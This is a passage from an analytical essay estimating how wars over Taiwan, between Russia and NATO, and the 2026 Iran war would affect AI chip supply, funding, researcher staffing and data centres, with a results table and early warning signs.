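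### China's position and the researchers it trained

China would also lose chips. Its companies buy some American processors made in Taiwan and rent computing power abroad, and a war would end both. Chinese factories can make AI chips with older equipment, but in smaller numbers, and they depend on foreign machine parts and memory. Capturing TSMC's plants would hardly solve the problem, since the plants need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who may have fled or refuse to work.

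But American export controls have already forced China to build its own supply, so it would lose a smaller share. By Segal's figures, the United States has five times as much AI computing as China. If the American stock stayed flat while China's doubled over two years, the lead would shrink to two and a half times. Doubling would be difficult for a country at war and short of imported fuel, so this is close to the best case for China.

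Beijing would also find it easier than Washington to decide who gets the chips. Segal describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces, and considers the stable relationship between the party and companies one of China's advantages. If the US government allocated chips, the two systems would become more alike, at least in computing.

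A war with China would strain American companies' staffing in a way that the war with Iran has not. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees are now American citizens. But if the government barred a quarter of the group from frontier work, nearly a tenth of the leading researchers would be lost to it, many times more than the 1 per cent or less who might resign in protest.

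The United States made this mistake in 1950, when it withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, so fear of spies would be reasonable in a war with China, but screening people by place of birth would drive away scientists the United States needs.

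In the low case, around 20 per cent of the remaining staff would try to avoid particular military projects, in line with the earlier estimate. That share might halve in the high case if Chinese missiles killed many Americans.

### Russia against NATO: the chips keep coming

A war between Russia and NATO would not damage Taiwan's chip factories, and the war in Ukraine gives some reason to expect chip production to continue. In March 2022 the fighting shut down two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the purified neon used in chipmaking. Chipmakers drew on stocks, found other suppliers and kept producing.

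The weak point would be the Netherlands, which is within range of Russian missiles and where ASML builds all the world's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Damage there would hardly affect the output of existing chip plants at first, but it would delay new plants everywhere. The high case assumes that these delays, together with more expensive capital, cut new supply by a fifth. The world's AI computing would then reach 3.4 times its pre-war level instead of four times.

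European governments would have more money but few European frontier models to spend it on. In the high case, they would have about $38 billion a year for AI, enough for three-quarters of a gigawatt of data centre capacity. Building that capacity would take much of the war. Until it was ready, European commanders would depend heavily on American software. NATO's headquarters already does, having bought a version of Palantir's Maven in 2025.

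The dependence is risky because Washington can interrupt the supply. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to press it into negotiations, and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. According to Censor.NET's *За п’ять років Росія може бути готовою до масштабної війни в Європі*, an American withdrawal from NATO or from bases in Europe would make a Russian attack on the Baltic states more likely. So Europe's access to American models would be least dependable when this war was most likely.

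The French developer Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so neither Washington nor Paris could switch off an army's copy. The models are good enough for translation, summaries and much staff work. But Mistral's largest fundraising of 2025 raised €1.7 billion, about one-fortieth of what Anthropic raised in its listing, and its models trail the best American ones. They would be least useful for cyber operations, where having a weaker model is the greatest disadvantage.

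Europe is much stronger in simpler AI. It has drone makers such as Helsing, and Ukrainian companies have more experience of guiding drones through jamming than anyone else in the West. Most of the early demand would be for drones and air defence, and European developers might meet much of it without a frontier model. Russia has no developer near the frontier either, so its army would put less pressure on NATO to have the best model than China's would.

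Willingness to do military work would depend partly on where staff are based. Mistral's engineers in Paris and Google DeepMind's in London would see the war as a threat to their own countries or close allies, and perhaps only one in ten would avoid military projects. In San Francisco, the share avoiding them would probably stay near one in five. France would have little need to use its requisition law on Mistral, which is already a willing supplier. No European government could compel an American developer to hand over a model stored in the United States. The American government would rely mostly on contracts and "any lawful use" clauses, and would also use priority orders in the high case.

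### The results

The table gives figures for the second year of each war. "Doublings" includes progress from both extra chips and better methods, and the private investment row uses the $725 billion that four American companies had planned for 2026.

| | Iran war, observed | Taiwan, low | Taiwan, high | Russia–NATO, low | Russia–NATO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defence money a year | $48bn military cost by November | $500bn | $1,800bn | $270bn | $1,050bn |
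| Extra AI money a year | no new full-year money | $5bn | $126bn | $3bn | $74bn |
| AI computing after two years, as a share of the no-war level | no visible effect after nine months | 48% | 25% | 100% | 85% |
| Doublings in two years (5 without war) | no visible effect | 3.9 | 3 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Fall in private investment that would cancel the extra AI money | none needed | 0.7% | 17% | 0.4% | 10% |
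| Staff who avoid military projects | unknown; about 1,000 signed the main letter | 20% | 10%, plus exclusions | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Likely legal steps | voluntary agreements with arms makers | priority orders, allocation of new chips | allocation of existing computing, perhaps a takeover law | contract terms | priority orders, requisition in France |

The money estimates are the least reliable, because each high case combines a large budget with a large share for AI. The computing estimates for Taiwan depend mostly on the assumption that the stock of chips would double each year without a war. If it would grow by only half each year, a flat stock would be 44 per cent of the no-war level.

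### Would war slow frontier AI?

On these figures, war slows frontier AI in three of the four cases. Even where military AI receives an extra $126 billion, the loss of chips slows progress more than the money speeds it up. The money would still shift work towards military uses, so armed forces could get better systems while frontier AI in general advanced more slowly.

Higher financing costs could have a similar effect even if no chips were lost. As the row on private investment shows, a small fall in that spending would cancel out the extra government money. In 1914 the New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months, although the United States was not yet at war. A similar closure would delay any AI developer's planned stock market listing.

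The Iran war is evidence against this fear, but only for a limited war. Oil prices rose, but Anthropic still completed its listing and Amazon raised its planned infrastructure spending. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports both Amazon's plan and its losses in the Gulf, which look small by comparison.

Energy prices are the weakest part of the case. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year at $70 per megawatt-hour uses about $600 million of electricity. Building it costs $50 billion, or $10 billion a year over five years. Doubling the price of power would therefore add about 6 per cent to the yearly cost. If the owner had borrowed the full $50 billion, a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would add $1 billion a year. A power shortage would be far more serious than a high price, especially in Europe.

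### What Iranian drones did to the Gulf data centres

Iran has shown that data centres can be targets. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that Iran struck three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the first days of the war. Two in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, and a drone landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Fire, power loss and firefighting water added to the damage.

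Some customer data is permanently lost, though less than some headlines suggest. Hindustan Times made the loss sound temporary, describing the sites as mostly offline while Amazon repaired them, with five services restored in each country and more than 130 still disrupted. But on 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (each a group of one or more data centres), according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved their data before a second Bahraini zone failed in April, and work continues on the other two Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

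Cloud companies normally keep copies of data in several zones so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't matter. That protection failed during the war in the Middle East because strikes damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). An enemy can do this deliberately, whereas an accident seldom affects more than one site.

The direct harm to frontier AI was probably slight, since these centres mainly served banks, shops and other businesses. The effect on future sites may be larger. OpenAI was to take a fifth of a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, at least $50 billion worth of capacity, but had not signed a lease by September. The Emirates are considering underground and dispersed buildings, which would raise the cost. Amazon and Microsoft are still building in the region, though further attacks are possible. CBS News'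 *Live Updates* quoted Trump on 4 December as saying that renewed Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense", and Iran might respond to them as it did in March.

In a Russia–NATO war, the comparable targets would be data centres in Poland, Finland and Germany. Refresher's *Rusko může zaútočit na NATO v příštích měsících* describes a scenario in which Russia fires missiles and drones at bases and supply hubs in NATO countries and calls it retaliation. Russia could easily add a data centre running military AI to those targets. China could strike sites in Japan in the same way. China would more probably use hackers or sabotage the power supply against the American mainland, because a missile attack there could bring a nuclear response.

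Large AI centres are easier to find than ordinary cloud sites, and each one holds far more expensive equipment. Developers could protect a finished model by keeping copies in many places, but a training run that needed one enormous cluster would remain vulnerable. They might have to divide it between smaller sites, which would slow it down.

### The 2026 calls to slow down, and talks with China

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The same month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both happened in the seventh month of the Iran war, so such efforts can evidently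 proceed during a limited war.

A war over Taiwan would probably end the dialogue. In August 2022 China cancelled or suspended eight sets of talks with the United States, including military ones, because the speaker of the House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. The military talks resumed only after the two presidents met in November 2023. A war would also make the incident channel more valuable, since each side would need a way to explain that a runaway program was not a deliberate attack, though the other might not believe it.

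American companies would find it much harder to agree on a slower pace during such a war. The Pentagon would want new models early, and anyone who proposed a delay would face accusations of helping China. But the chip shortage would slow companies down even without an agreement. It would also make secret training harder, because a developer could not easily buy tens of thousands of extra processors unnoticed. A government with the power to allocate computing could refuse it to a training run it thought dangerous, although in wartime it would more likely provide it.

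A Russian war against NATO might not end the dialogue between the United States and China. In May 1972 President Nixon signed the first nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, which Moscow was arming. Rivals can evidently negotiate about their most dangerous weapons while on opposite sides of a war elsewhere. China's help for Russia would strain the talks, and open deliveries of weapons might end them. European governments, which have generally favoured stricter AI rules than Washington, would have new reasons to relax them for defence.

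### Early signs

The first political sign to watch for Taiwan is the presidential election of January 2028. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, thinks Xi Jinping probably won't attack if Taiwan avoids his declared red lines, and that a change of government in Taipei would lower the risk further. New appointments to China's depleted military command would matter more for its ability to attack than for its intent. If a blockade began, whether natural gas tankers still reached Taiwan would show which case was unfolding. If they turned back for more than two weeks, chip production would probably stop.

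A ceasefire in Ukraine could allow Russia to start preparing for another war in Europe. Danish military intelligence estimated in February 2025 that Russia could fight a local war about six months after the fighting in Ukraine stopped or froze, a regional war in the Baltic after two years, and a large one after five. Censor.NET repeats these periods without saying when they begin, which makes the threat sound more immediate than it is. UNN's *NATO warned of an intensification of Russian missile and drone attacks* (2026) reports that Russia can now build up stocks of missiles instead of firing them as fast as it makes them. Russia also lost about 35,000 more soldiers in 2026 than it recruited, so it seems more likely to begin with missiles and drones than with a large ground attack. American troop withdrawals from Europe would be a worse sign than either development.

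The price of renting AI chips would show fairly quickly whether money or computing power was in shorter supply. If defence budgets rose while rental prices stayed flat, chips would still be reaching buyers and extra money could buy more capacity. If prices doubled within a few months, larger budgets would add little capacity, and a government request for lists of who owned which chips would suggest that government allocation would come next. Technology companies' quarterly investment plans would show whether private spending was falling. In Europe, military tenders would show whether governments required models to run on government machines, which would favour Mistral over OpenAI.
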